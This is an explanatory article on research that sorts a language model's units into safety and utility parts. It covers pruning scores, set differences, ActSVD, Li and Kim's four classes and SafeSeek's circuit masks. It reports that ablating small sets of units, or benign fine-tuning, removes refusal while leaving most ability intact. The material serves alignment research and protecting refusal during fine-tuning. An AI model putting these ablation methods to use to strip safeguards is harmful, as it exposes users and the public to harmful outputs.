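# Sorting a language model's components into safety and reasoning parts, and protecting the safety parts

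## What it means to sort a model's parts by function

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A model that helps with chemistry homework will normally refuse to explain how to make a bomb, and the same network produces both responses. Researchers have tried to find out whether different parts of the network produce the two kinds of response. They score individual parts, or switch them off, to see which ones refusal depends on and which ones mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning depend on, then compare the two sets. Nearly all of this work uses openly available models with roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network).

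Researchers look for the parts behind refusal because refusal is easy to lose. Training a model further for a new job often makes it more likely to help with harmful requests, even when the new training data are harmless. If the parts behind refusal were few and separate, a developer could lock them and train the rest freely. Li and Kim (2024) argue in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that a model that can fulfil a malicious request already has the knowledge to do so, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing. They argue that this two-way choice should need few parts.

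### Heads, neurons and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to each token's list. The running total is the residual stream, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer's work on it as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

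x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here x is the stream as it enters the layer and x″ is the stream as it leaves.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head compares the current token with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a transformed mixture of their contents to the current token's stream. In "she put the violin back in its case", a head might carry information from "violin" to "case", so that later layers can represent "case" as a container rather than a legal case.

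The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) consists of thousands of neurons and works on one token at a time. Each neuron has one set of weights that determines which pattern in the stream activates it and another that determines what it adds back to the stream.

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the weights produce from an input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Someone who wants to protect refusal can try to keep the weights from changing, or to keep the activations for a given prompt from changing.

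Researchers have not agreed on what size of part to sort. In *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a part can be a single weight, a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. The choice greatly affects how many parts there are to sort. In five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. It counts only neurons in the MLP, while *SafeSeek* also uses the word for parts of attention blocks. A claim that 1% of neurons carry safety therefore means different things in different papers.

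A part may also have more than one function. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, because networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A developer who freezes such a neuron to preserve refusal also freezes its other uses.

### What switching a part off can show

Because every part adds its output to the same stream, any part can affect any later one. Li and Subramani treat the model as a graph, with parts as nodes and these influences as connections. A circuit is a small portion of the graph that produces a given behaviour. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching it off and seeing what the model can no longer do.

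Sorting a model's parts by function is much like finding which circuit powers a kettle. If you switch off one breaker and the kettle stops working, that circuit is necessary. If you then switch that breaker back on and all the others off, and the kettle still boils, the circuit is also sufficient. The main switch is necessary too, but switching it off cuts power to the whole house, so it doesn't help you find the kettle's circuit. If two circuits fed the kettle, switching off either one alone would change nothing, and you would wrongly conclude that neither powers it.

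To test what parts of a model do, the experimenter sets the chosen activations to zero, or removes the parts outright, and runs the tests again. Li and Kim removed the 1.4% of units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that their scores tied most closely to safety. The harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests the model fulfils, rose from 15.5% to 86.5%, while average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks fell from 61.2% to 57.6%. A large rise in harmful responses with a much smaller loss of accuracy is roughly the result to expect if the removed units mainly serve safety.

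Removing almost any part of a model does some damage, so a fair test needs a comparison. Li and Subramani also remove a random set of parts with the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. They define necessity as accuracy after the random removal minus accuracy after removing the circuit, all divided by the intact model's accuracy. If a model scored 80% intact, 72% after the random removal and 20% without the circuit, necessity would be (72 − 20) / 80, or 0.65.

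Their results suggest that parts are hard to sort by function. On six tasks, from addition to school science questions, most circuits of heads and MLP blocks passed the necessity test. But removing another task's circuit hurt nearly as much, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding circuits and 5.4 for another. Many of these circuits were, in effect, parts the model needs for many tasks. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific, but they varied widely from one example to the next. At the median, about 4% of the neurons found for one example belonged to the set common to the task, against 78% to 89% for heads and blocks. None of the six tasks was refusal, so the result may not carry over, but anyone defining a safety region also has to choose between coarse parts and fine ones.

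### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as customer-service conversations or worked mathematics problems. Each step adjusts the weights to make the desired answers more likely. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model.

Many experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *LoRA*. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the company Thinking Machines writes the new weight matrix as W′ = W + γBA, where W is the original matrix, B and A are the small trained ones and γ is a constant. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two added matrices hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of that. Thinking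 Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the developer chooses a few settings well.

LoRA freezes every original weight, but refusals still weaken because the matrices it adds change what each layer computes. Protecting a part must therefore at least mean adding nothing to it, and even then the part will receive altered inputs from the layers below.

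Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that training on harmless data can make a model less safe. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Its harmful-response rate on 330 test requests rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on just 100 Alpaca examples, after which its harmful-response rate was 75.4%. The same training did much less damage to two other abilities they had taught their models.

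The kind of fine-tuning data affects how much refusal a model loses, though perhaps not consistently. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the harmful-response rate rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data caused most of the damage. Training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, mostly left refusal intact, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still fulfilled at most 1.4% of harmful requests afterward. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of refusal for the same model and dataset after LoRA training. The training recipe may explain the conflict, since Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Chance may also explain it,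 since repeating a run with a different random seed moved the harmful-response rate by up to 26 points in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might upset the balance between helping and declining. The rate of harmful responses cannot show whether a model no longer detects that a request is harmful, or detects it and answers anyway.

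To tell these apart, Cao and colleagues fitted probes on each original model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Probes are simple classifiers that take activations as input. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that fulfilled 91.7% of harmful requests. The change appeared slightly later, at the last chat-format token before the answer begins. In the versions with weakened refusal, the probes at this token missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, compared with at most 3% at the last token of the request.

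In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, the model began to lay out a plan. The probe's reading, taken just before the answer, dropped from 1.02 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one. After training on GSM8K instead, the reading was 1.01 and the model still refused.

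This is good evidence that recognition largely survives, but it has limits. The probes were weaker to begin with on requests from sources outside their training data, and on those requests the weakened models kept only 84% of the original separation at the request and 46% just before the answer. A probe can also show that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the later shift causes the compliance.

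Intervening on a model gives more direct evidence that harmfulness and refusal are distinct. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests, and a separate refusal direction. Adding either one to the activations for a harmless request could make the model refuse it. They then asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

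A commenter on the authors' LessWrong post objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, so the refusal direction had arguably failed to produce a refusal. The authors conceded that the direction may work at a shallow level, by producing the words of refusal. It would still be distinct from the harmfulness direction, but its name would overstate what it does. *HARC* (2026) finds that the gap between the two directions is widest in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and finds a similar structure across five model families.

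Recognising harm mostly means understanding the request. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, count recognition as utility, the model's general ability, and only the refusal that follows as safety. An ablation that stops a model refusing could have disabled either step. If Cao and colleagues are right about what harmless training damages, a developer who locked only the recognition parts would be protecting parts that were hardly at risk.

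### Three criteria for a safety region

A safety region is the set of parts that a method marks as important for refusing. Li and colleagues propose three criteria for a useful safety region.

- Reliability: changing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests. The change can be an ablation, a scaling up or down, or a freeze during harmful fine-tuning.
- Locality: changing the region leaves the model's other abilities alone. The main switch in the fuse box would fail here.
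- Convergent identifiability: different sets of harmful requests lead to the same region. A search that uses questions about cybercrime and one that uses questions about drugs should end up at the same parts.

Li and colleagues found that earlier studies had checked reliability and locality to some extent but not convergence, and they found only low to moderate overlap in their own tests of it. Convergence matters in practice because a developer cannot test every kind of harmful request in advance, and a region that depends on the requests used to find it may not cover the others. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of harm than refusal directions do, which is one possible reason for poor convergence.

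A developer may also not need convergence, because a large network could contain several sets of parts, any of which would preserve refusal if frozen. Li and colleagues present their result as a diagnosis of inconsistency, not as proof that existing methods fail in the settings where they have worked. But they also raise the possibility that freezing a region would not be enough, because other neurons could take over its function.

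### What "safety" means in these experiments

In most of this work, a model counts as safe if it does not fulfil harmful requests, and another model usually grades its answers. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the answer and a set of grading rules, and asked for a score from 1 to 5. Their harmful-response rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, scored answers in two ways, by checking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by using a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to detect harmful content. Cao and colleagues had two models sort answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text. The two models agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases after LoRA training and 93.3% after full fine-tuning, but no human labelled the answers.

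These differences make rates hard to compare across papers, and they matter most in ablation experiments, where models often break and produce gibberish. A phrase-matching test counts gibberish as a non-refusal because it contains no stock apology, while a harmfulness grader may well rate the same output as safe. A model that refuses every request also has a harmful-response rate of zero, so researchers need to test ordinary ability as well.

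Refusal tests also cover only part of what people usually mean by AI safety. The typical test is one harmful request followed by one written answer. It cannot show whether a model deceives a user who asked something innocent, or whether an agent (a model that acts through software tools) deletes files or leaks data while carrying out a permitted task. Li and colleagues leave open how far evaluations of safety regions reflect safety in real use. Cao and colleagues make no claims about the behaviour of models that write out their reasoning before answering, and they switched that mode off in the Qwen3 models they tested.

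## Scoring components and sorting them into classes

To look for a safety region, researchers give every part of a model two scores. One measures how much the part matters when the model refuses a harmful request, and the other measures how much it matters when the model does ordinary work. They then pick a cutoff for each score and treat the parts that are above the refusal cutoff but below the ordinary-work cutoff as candidates for the safety region.

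In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed the version of this procedure that Li and Kim later adapted, and applied it to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their safety region consists of scattered individual weights rather than neurons in the usual sense.

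### Collecting refusals and ordinary answers

The safety dataset has to contain the behaviour researchers want to locate. Wei and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public test set, and kept the refusals, which gave them 7,220 pairs of request and refusal. They held back another 100 instructions for testing. For the utility dataset they used Alpaca-Cleaned, a tidied version of the Alpaca instructions. They removed safety-related pairs by searching for sensitive phrases, because refusals in the utility data would have raised the utility scores of the weights they were looking for. That left 45,874 pairs. They computed each score from a sample of 128 pairs.

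They also made a short version of the safety dataset that kept only the opening judgement of each response, such as "I am sorry". With it, they located safety weights about as well as with the full refusals.

### Two ways to score a weight

Wei and colleagues took both of their scores from pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting the weights that rank lowest in importance, but they used the rankings to find the highest-ranked weights.

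The Wanda score comes from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023). For the weight that connects input j to output i, it is

Wanda score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Here |W_ij| is the absolute value of the weight, and ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over the dataset. A weight of 0.2 on an input with norm 50 scores 10, while a weight of 2 on an input with norm 1 scores 2, so deleting the smaller weight would change the layer's output more. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a report on compressing a Polish language model, explains that weight size alone is a poor guide to importance in language models because a few activation dimensions are consistently much larger than the rest.

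Wanda therefore estimates how much a layer's immediate output would change if the weight were removed. It does not account for what later layers do with that output, even though a large change in one layer may not change the answer.

SNIP, a pruning score from 2019, estimates the effect on the answer itself. It starts from the loss, which is low when the model considers the response in the dataset likely:

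L(x) = −log p(response | prompt)

SNIP score = average over examples of |W_ij × ∂L(x)/∂W_ij|

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W_ij, so multiplying that change by the gradient gives a linear estimate of the change in loss. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.04, removing it should change the loss by about 0.02. A high score on the safety dataset means the model's tendency to produce those refusals depends heavily on the weight.

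Wei and colleagues take the absolute value of a weight's score on each example before averaging, because otherwise a weight that makes one refusal more likely and another less likely could average out to zero. But the absolute value discards the direction of the effect, so a weight that works against refusal can score as high as one that supports it. SNIP also scores each weight with all the others in place, so two weights that can substitute for each other may both score low.

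The scores also cover different stages of the model's work. For Wanda, Wei and colleagues counted only activations on the tokens of the response, not the request. SNIP can also give high scores to weights that process the request, because the loss on the refusal depends on them too. A Wanda ranking is therefore closer to a ranking of weights that help write refusals, while a SNIP ranking may also include weights that help recognise harm.

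Later pruning research has combined the two ideas. *Wanda++* (2025), for example, adds gradient information to the Wanda score.

To check the scores, Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that scored lowest for safety. In the 7B model, this left average accuracy above 50% and made the model slightly harder to attack, while deleting a random 10% of weights pushed accuracy below 50%. The rankings therefore contain information. In the 13B model, deleting the weights with the lowest SNIP scores again made the model slightly harder to attack, but deleting those with the lowest Wanda scores made it easier to attack.

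### Subtracting the utility list

The weights that scored highest for safety were, in effect, weights that the model needed for everything, including writing a coherent refusal, so a high safety score alone doesn't make them the safety region. When Wei and colleagues removed these weights from the 7B model, it stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on seven ordinary tests also fell from 58% to about 35%. Guessing would score about 36%, because three of the tests offer two answers per question and four offer four.

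Their remedy was the set difference:

S(p, q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p)

Sˢ(q) is the set of weights in the top q% by safety score, and Sᵘ(p) is the set in the top p% by utility score. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the weights that rank high for safety but not for utility. Weights are ranked within each row of a matrix, so each is compared only with others feeding the same output. SNIP was used here because it had done slightly better than Wanda in early trials.

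When the safety and utility lists each held the top 5% of weights, 2.41% of all weights were on the safety list but not the utility list. A little over half of the safety list was therefore also on the utility list, compared with about 5% if the two lists were unrelated. The lists overlapped less in MLP layers than in attention layers.

Removing that 2.41% raised the harmful-response rate on plain requests from about zero to 92% and lowered average accuracy from 58% to 51%. The weights were therefore necessary for refusal in that model, and refusal depended on them much more than accuracy on the ordinary tests did. The paper's often-quoted figure of about 3% of parameters comes from results like this.

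But the separation is less clean than the abstract's "without significantly impacting utility" suggests. The fall from 58% to 51% removes roughly a third of the model's accuracy above chance on these tests. Wei and colleagues also counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, so damaged or incoherent answers may account for some of the 92%. And they tried many pairs of cutoffs and reported the best trade-offs on the same 100 test requests, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

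The size of the region also depends on how hard one tests refusal. With less than 1% of the weights removed, the 7B model still refused most plain requests. In one such setting, it fulfilled 6% of them and its accuracy stayed at 58%. But attacks designed to defeat refusal then succeeded nearly every time. Removing 3% of the weights was therefore necessary only to break refusal under normal use.

They also compared the set difference with probing. Probes on about half of the attention heads in the 7B model distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, and the lowest accuracy for any head was 78%. But at the same level of the model's remaining accuracy, removing the heads with the highest probe accuracy reduced refusal less than removing the set difference. Information about harm is available almost everywhere in the network, so refusal need not depend on a head that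 carries it.

### The same subtraction with directions

The set difference either includes or excludes a whole weight, even if that weight serves both functions. Wei and colleagues' second method can divide such an overlap because it works with directions in a layer's output instead of single weights.

A layer's output for one token is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The layer's matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which moves the output along a single direction. The number of independent pieces is the matrix's rank, which is 4,096 for the matrices in the 7B model. Wei and colleagues also call each piece a "rank".

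They ran the refusals through the model, collected each layer's outputs, and used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the few directions that accounted for most of those outputs. They call this ActSVD. Doing the same with the utility data gave a second set of directions. They then computed

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

and replaced the matrix W with W − ΔW. Πˢ keeps only the part of an output that lies along the safety directions. Πᵘ does the same for the utility directions, and I leaves everything as it is, so I − Πᵘ discards whatever lies along the utility directions. ΔW is therefore the part of the layer that serves the safety directions and is at right angles to the utility ones.

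In two dimensions, suppose the utility direction is (1, 0) and the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the two partly overlap. A layer output of (6, 8) lies entirely along the safety direction. The method excludes the part along the utility direction, (6, 0), from what it subtracts. It subtracts only the remaining (0, 8), so the layer now outputs (6, 0). For any input, this leaves the output along the utility directions unchanged.

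This gave a cleaner separation in the 7B model. In one setting, Wei and colleagues protected the top 96 utility directions and used only the top six safety directions. The harmful-response rate rose to 71%, while average accuracy stayed at 58%. Without the subtraction, removing even the top safety direction cut accuracy to 38%. The headline figure of 2.5% of ranks comes from their upper limit on removals, fewer than 100 out of 4,096, but the setting that reached 71% changed at most six.

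The 13B model's components were harder to separate. Settings that kept accuracy at 60% or more raised the harmful-response rate to only 30–41%, and the setting that raised it to 91% reduced accuracy to 52%. Both models come from one family, a limitation that Wei and colleagues attribute to the shortage of strongly aligned open models. Although the safety weights were necessary for refusal, freezing them did little to preserve it during fine-tuning.

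### Li and Kim's four classes

The set difference picks out one group and leaves the rest of the model unsorted. Li and Kim, who first posted their paper in October 2024 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2026, put every part into one of four classes:

- Safety-critical units matter mainly for refusing.
- Utility-critical units matter mainly for ordinary tasks.
- Complex units contribute to both.
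- Redundant units contribute little to either.

In the first version, the first two classes were called "exclusive safety units" and "exclusive utility units". The Li and Kim paper at ICLR uses the current names. These fit the evidence better because ablation can show that a function depends on a part, but not that the part has no other function.

Their units are larger than Wei and colleagues' weights. An attention or MLP block has a first matrix that produces intermediate activations and a second matrix that turns them into the block's output. A unit is one of the channels between the two, and removing it deletes all its connections on both sides. Its score is

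I_j = variance of x_j × ‖W_j‖²

where x_j is the activation of channel j and W_j is the column of weights that carries it into the second matrix. Li and Kim adapted the score from another pruning method. Each unit gets a safety score I_S from one dataset and a utility score I_U from the other.

A channel whose activation is always 5 has a large norm but zero variance, so Wanda, which uses the norm, could rank it high, while this variance-based score would be zero. A zero score makes sense for pruning, since the channel adds the same constant whatever the input. But when the aim is to locate refusal, the score could miss a channel that responds equally strongly to every harmful request. Its variance on a dataset of harmful requests would be zero, even if refusal depended on it.

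Li and Kim then classify the units with the lowest sum, I_U + I_S, as redundant. Among the others, the units with the largest I_S − I_U are safety-critical, and those with the largest I_U − I_S are utility-critical. The remaining units are complex. To set the cutoffs, Li and Kim removed different shares of units and looked at how much each removal hurt refusal and accuracy.

The table gives the results for the two main models. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Accuracy is an average over six ordinary tests.

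| Units removed | Share of units | Accuracy | Harmful-response rate, with system prompt | Harmful-response rate, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat: none | 0% | 58.3% | 3% | 18% |
| Safety-critical | 1.3% | 56.9% | 19% | 84% |
| Utility-critical | 13.3% | 42.7% | 23% | 48% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 55.5% | 6% | 19% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct: none | 0% | 61.2% | 2% | 29% |
| Safety-critical | 1.4% | 57.6% | 80% | 93% |
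| Utility-critical | 6.8% | 44.4% | 16% | 24% |
| Redundant | 6.6% | 60.8% | 1% | 24% |

In Llama 2, removing the 1.3% of units classed as safety-critical damaged refusal far more than removing the 14.8% classed as redundant. This makes it hard to argue that refusal collapses whenever any part of the network is removed. But Li and Kim chose the redundant units for their low scores, so this is a weaker test than a comparison with a random set of the same size.

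The system prompt made a large difference in Llama 2. With it, the model still refused about four-fifths of harmful requests after losing its safety-critical units. Wei and colleagues also used a system prompt when they tested plain requests, and removing 2.41% of weights produced an attack success rate of 92%, though accuracy fell more. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison. Still, Li and Kim's 1.3% of units does not seem to include everything that refusal in Llama 2 relies on, while a similar share in Llama 3 came much closer to including everything refusal relies on there.

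Removing the utility-critical units is the reverse test, and its results are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell towards the level of guessing in both models, as expected. In Llama 2, the harmful-response rate without a system prompt also rose from 18% to 48%, which suggests that refusal depended on some of those units too. But the removal also badly damaged both models. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 6.5 to 180 in Llama 2 and from 7.7 to 269 in Llama 3. Whether such a model's output counts as a refusal may depend mostly on how the grader treats nonsense.

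The table has no row for the complex units, and Li and Kim report no ablation of them, although they make up about 71% of Llama 2 and, by subtraction, about 85% of Llama 3. Li and Kim interpret this class as general knowledge that both refusing and ordinary tasks draw on. That is plausible, but the sorting rule doesn't test it, because it puts a unit in this class only when the unit doesn't qualify for the other three.

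The size of the complex class also limits what we can conclude from the small safety-critical class. Li and Kim conclude that safety relies on the safety-critical units but does not consist of them, and that the two functions are deeply intertwined in most of the model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, similarly argues that finding localised parts supports the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model.

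A unit's class can also change with training. When Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, another general instruction dataset, and sorted the units again, more than half of the safety-critical units had become complex, and some complex units had become utility-critical. They interpret this as fine-tuning converting units from safety to other work, so they tried freezing the safety-critical units and, separately, training only the redundant ones. Some of these changes may be smaller than "conversion" suggests, because a unit close to a cutoff can change class after a small change in its scores.

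### Sorting eight neurons by hand

A small example with eight invented neurons shows the effect of a cutoff. Each neuron has a safety score and a utility score from 0 to 10. Under the first rule, a score of 6 or more counts as high. A neuron is safety-critical if only its safety score is high, utility-critical if only its utility score is high, complex if both are high, and redundant if neither is. The second rule lowers only the utility cutoff, from 6 to 5.

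The third rule follows Li and Kim in using the sum and difference of a neuron's safety and utility scores. A neuron is redundant if the two scores add up to 6 or less. Otherwise, it is safety-critical if its safety score is at least 5 points higher than its utility score, utility-critical if its utility score is at least 5 points higher than its safety score, and complex in all other cases.

| Neuron | Safety score | Utility score | Both cutoffs at 6 | Utility cutoff lowered to 5 | Sum and difference |
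| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 2 | safety-critical | safety-critical | safety-critical |
| B | 8 | 8 | complex | complex | complex |
| C | 7 | 5 | safety-critical | complex | complex |
| D | 6 | 1 | safety-critical | safety-critical | safety-critical |
| E | 3 | 9 | utility-critical | utility-critical | utility-critical |
| F | 2 | 7 | utility-critical | utility-critical | utility-critical |
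| G | 4 | 4 | redundant | redundant | complex |
| H | 1 | 5 | redundant | utility-critical | redundant |

With both cutoffs at 6, the safety-critical neurons are A, C and D. Lowering the utility cutoff to 5 moves C from safety-critical to complex and H from redundant to utility-critical, even though the network hasn't changed. A developer who freezes the safety-critical neurons would then freeze A and D but not C.

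The third rule puts C in the same class but G in a different one. G has middling scores on both datasets, so it counts as redundant under a rule that requires one high score, and as complex under a rule that only requires it to rank above the bottom of the combined ranking. How the researchers defined the classes could therefore explain part of the difference between a model that is 71% complex and one that is 85% complex.

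A and D keep their class under all three rules, so a researcher could reasonably have more confidence in how they are classified. But a change of data could still change their class. Suppose D helps the model write polite apologies. It would be active in nearly every refusal, and if the utility dataset contained few apologies, its utility score would be low and it would look like a safety neuron. Adding customer-service conversations to that dataset might raise its utility score from 1 to 6 and reclassify it as complex.

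The same problem could affect reasoning. Wei and colleagues built their utility list from general Alpaca instructions, so they subtracted the weights that matter for those instructions. A weight that matters mainly for long mathematical derivations might have had a low utility score on that data. If it also contributed to refusals, it would have ended up in the safety region. A developer who froze that region before training the model on mathematics would then have frozen some of the weights that needed to change.

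## Extracting a complete safety circuit

Wei and colleagues score each part of a model separately, as do Li and Kim. Even if every score were accurate, the top-scoring parts might not be enough to produce a refusal. Suppose attention heads A and B both pass information about harm to neuron C, which starts the apology. Because either head can stand in for the other, both score near zero. Neuron C scores high, but it can't start the apology without input from A or B, so a list containing only C is missing part of the circuit.

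Real models contain backups of this kind. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews experiments in which other heads increased their contribution after researchers switched off the important ones. Different tests can also identify different parts when a behaviour needs several of them at once. Damaging any one of them in a normal run stops the behaviour, so this test identifies them all. Restoring only one in a damaged run usually isn't enough to bring the behaviour back, so this test identifies only the part that produces the output.

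The way researchers run a circuit also affects how complete it looks. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, explain that many researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with ones from an altered prompt, which still carry much of the original information. The circuits typically fail when those activations are set to zero instead. Chen and colleagues tested ACDC, an older search method that removes connections one at a time, on a task in which GPT-2 has to work out which of two named people receives something. ACDC kept an average of 353 connections with altered-prompt activations and 2,195 with zeros, and accuracy was 91% and 88% respectively.

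Instead of ranking the parts, one can choose them all together by numerical optimisation. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) did this for the connections between parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), optimisation found much smaller circuits than picking the parts with the highest gradient-based scores, though in models trained to have unusually few nonzero weights. But *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models, and found that optimisation and ranking by gradient-based scores were both among the best at locating circuits.

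### One switch per part

Yu and colleagues applied optimisation to safety in SafeSeek, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026. They keep the model's weights fixed and give each unit u an adjustable number z_u, which they convert into a mask value between 0 and 1:

m_u = sigmoid(z_u)

They multiply the unit's output by this value, so 1 leaves the unit unchanged and 0 switches it off. In the general version of the method, the optimiser adjusts all the z_u together to minimise

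loss = D_KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ × Σ m_u

The first term is the faithfulness loss. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the masked model's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, and is zero if they are identical. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the number of units left on. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Roughly, a unit stays on if switching it off would increase the first term by more than it would reduce the second.

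A circuit either includes a unit or leaves it out, so each final mask value must be 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues round the values during training as well as at the end, turning a unit on if m_u is above a cutoff, such as 0.5, and off otherwise. If they rounded only at the end, the circuit might come to rely on units running at, say, 30% strength, which rounding would then remove.

Rounding makes the gradient zero, which leaves the optimiser with no information about which units to switch off. If m_u moves from 0.55 to 0.54, for example, the rounded value stays at 1 and the loss doesn't change. The straight-through estimator solves this by using the rounded value when the model runs and ignoring the rounding when it computes gradients. Yu and colleagues start every z_u at 0.2, which gives a mask value of about 0.55, so every unit is on at first. If gradient updates push a unit's mask value below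 0.5, the unit switches off.

These gradients are only approximate, but the search fails without them. When Yu and colleagues searched for a safety circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the estimator, removing the units they found raised the harmful-response rate to only 21.1% and cut accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, to 41.9%. With the estimator, the harmful-response rate was 96.9% and accuracy was 67.6%. The search makes 100 passes through 100 examples and takes only about 30 minutes.

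### Two masks over one network

Yu and colleagues find a safety circuit by training two masks over the same network. One selects a small circuit that should refuse every harmful request, even those the full model would not refuse. The other selects a dense remainder that should keep the model's other abilities but no longer refuse.

A penalty controls the size of the two sets and their overlap. If r is a unit's mask value in the remainder and c its value in the circuit, the unit adds

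α × r × c + β × (1 − r) + γ × c

The first term penalises overlap, the second penalises leaving a unit out of the remainder, and the third penalises including it in the circuit. In their neuron-only search for a safety circuit, Yu and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1. A unit then adds the following amounts, treating each mask as simply on or off:

| Where the unit belongs | Overlap | Missing from remainder | In circuit | Total |
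| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remainder only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A unit in the circuit adds 2 to the penalty whether or not it is also in the remainder. With these settings, the penalty keeps the circuit small and the remainder large but doesn't discourage overlap between them. A unit leaves the remainder only if it interferes with answering harmful requests. The main experiment, which combined whole attention heads with MLP neurons, used other coefficients, so this calculation doesn't directly apply to it.

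### Removing the circuit

The necessity test switches off the safety circuit and runs the rest of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit was 3.03% of the attention heads, or about 31 of 1,024, and 0.79% of the neurons. Yu and colleagues tested the remaining model on LLM-LAT, the collection of harmful requests they drew their training examples from, and on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. Llama Guard 3, a classifier model, graded the answers. MMLU tests general knowledge, and HellaSwag tests everyday understanding.

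| Network | Harmful-response rate, LLM-LAT | Harmful-response rate, AgentHarm | MMLU | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, intact | 0.8% | 7.9% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama, remainder | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama, circuit alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B, intact | 0.3% | 6.3% | 77.1% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3, remainder | 99.2% | 94.2% | 74.9% | 52.5% |
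| Qwen3, circuit alone | 2.3% | 7.8% | not reported | not reported |

Refusal collapsed in both models. It also collapsed on AgentHarm, which was not used in the search, so the masks' effect extends beyond the 100 examples used to find them.

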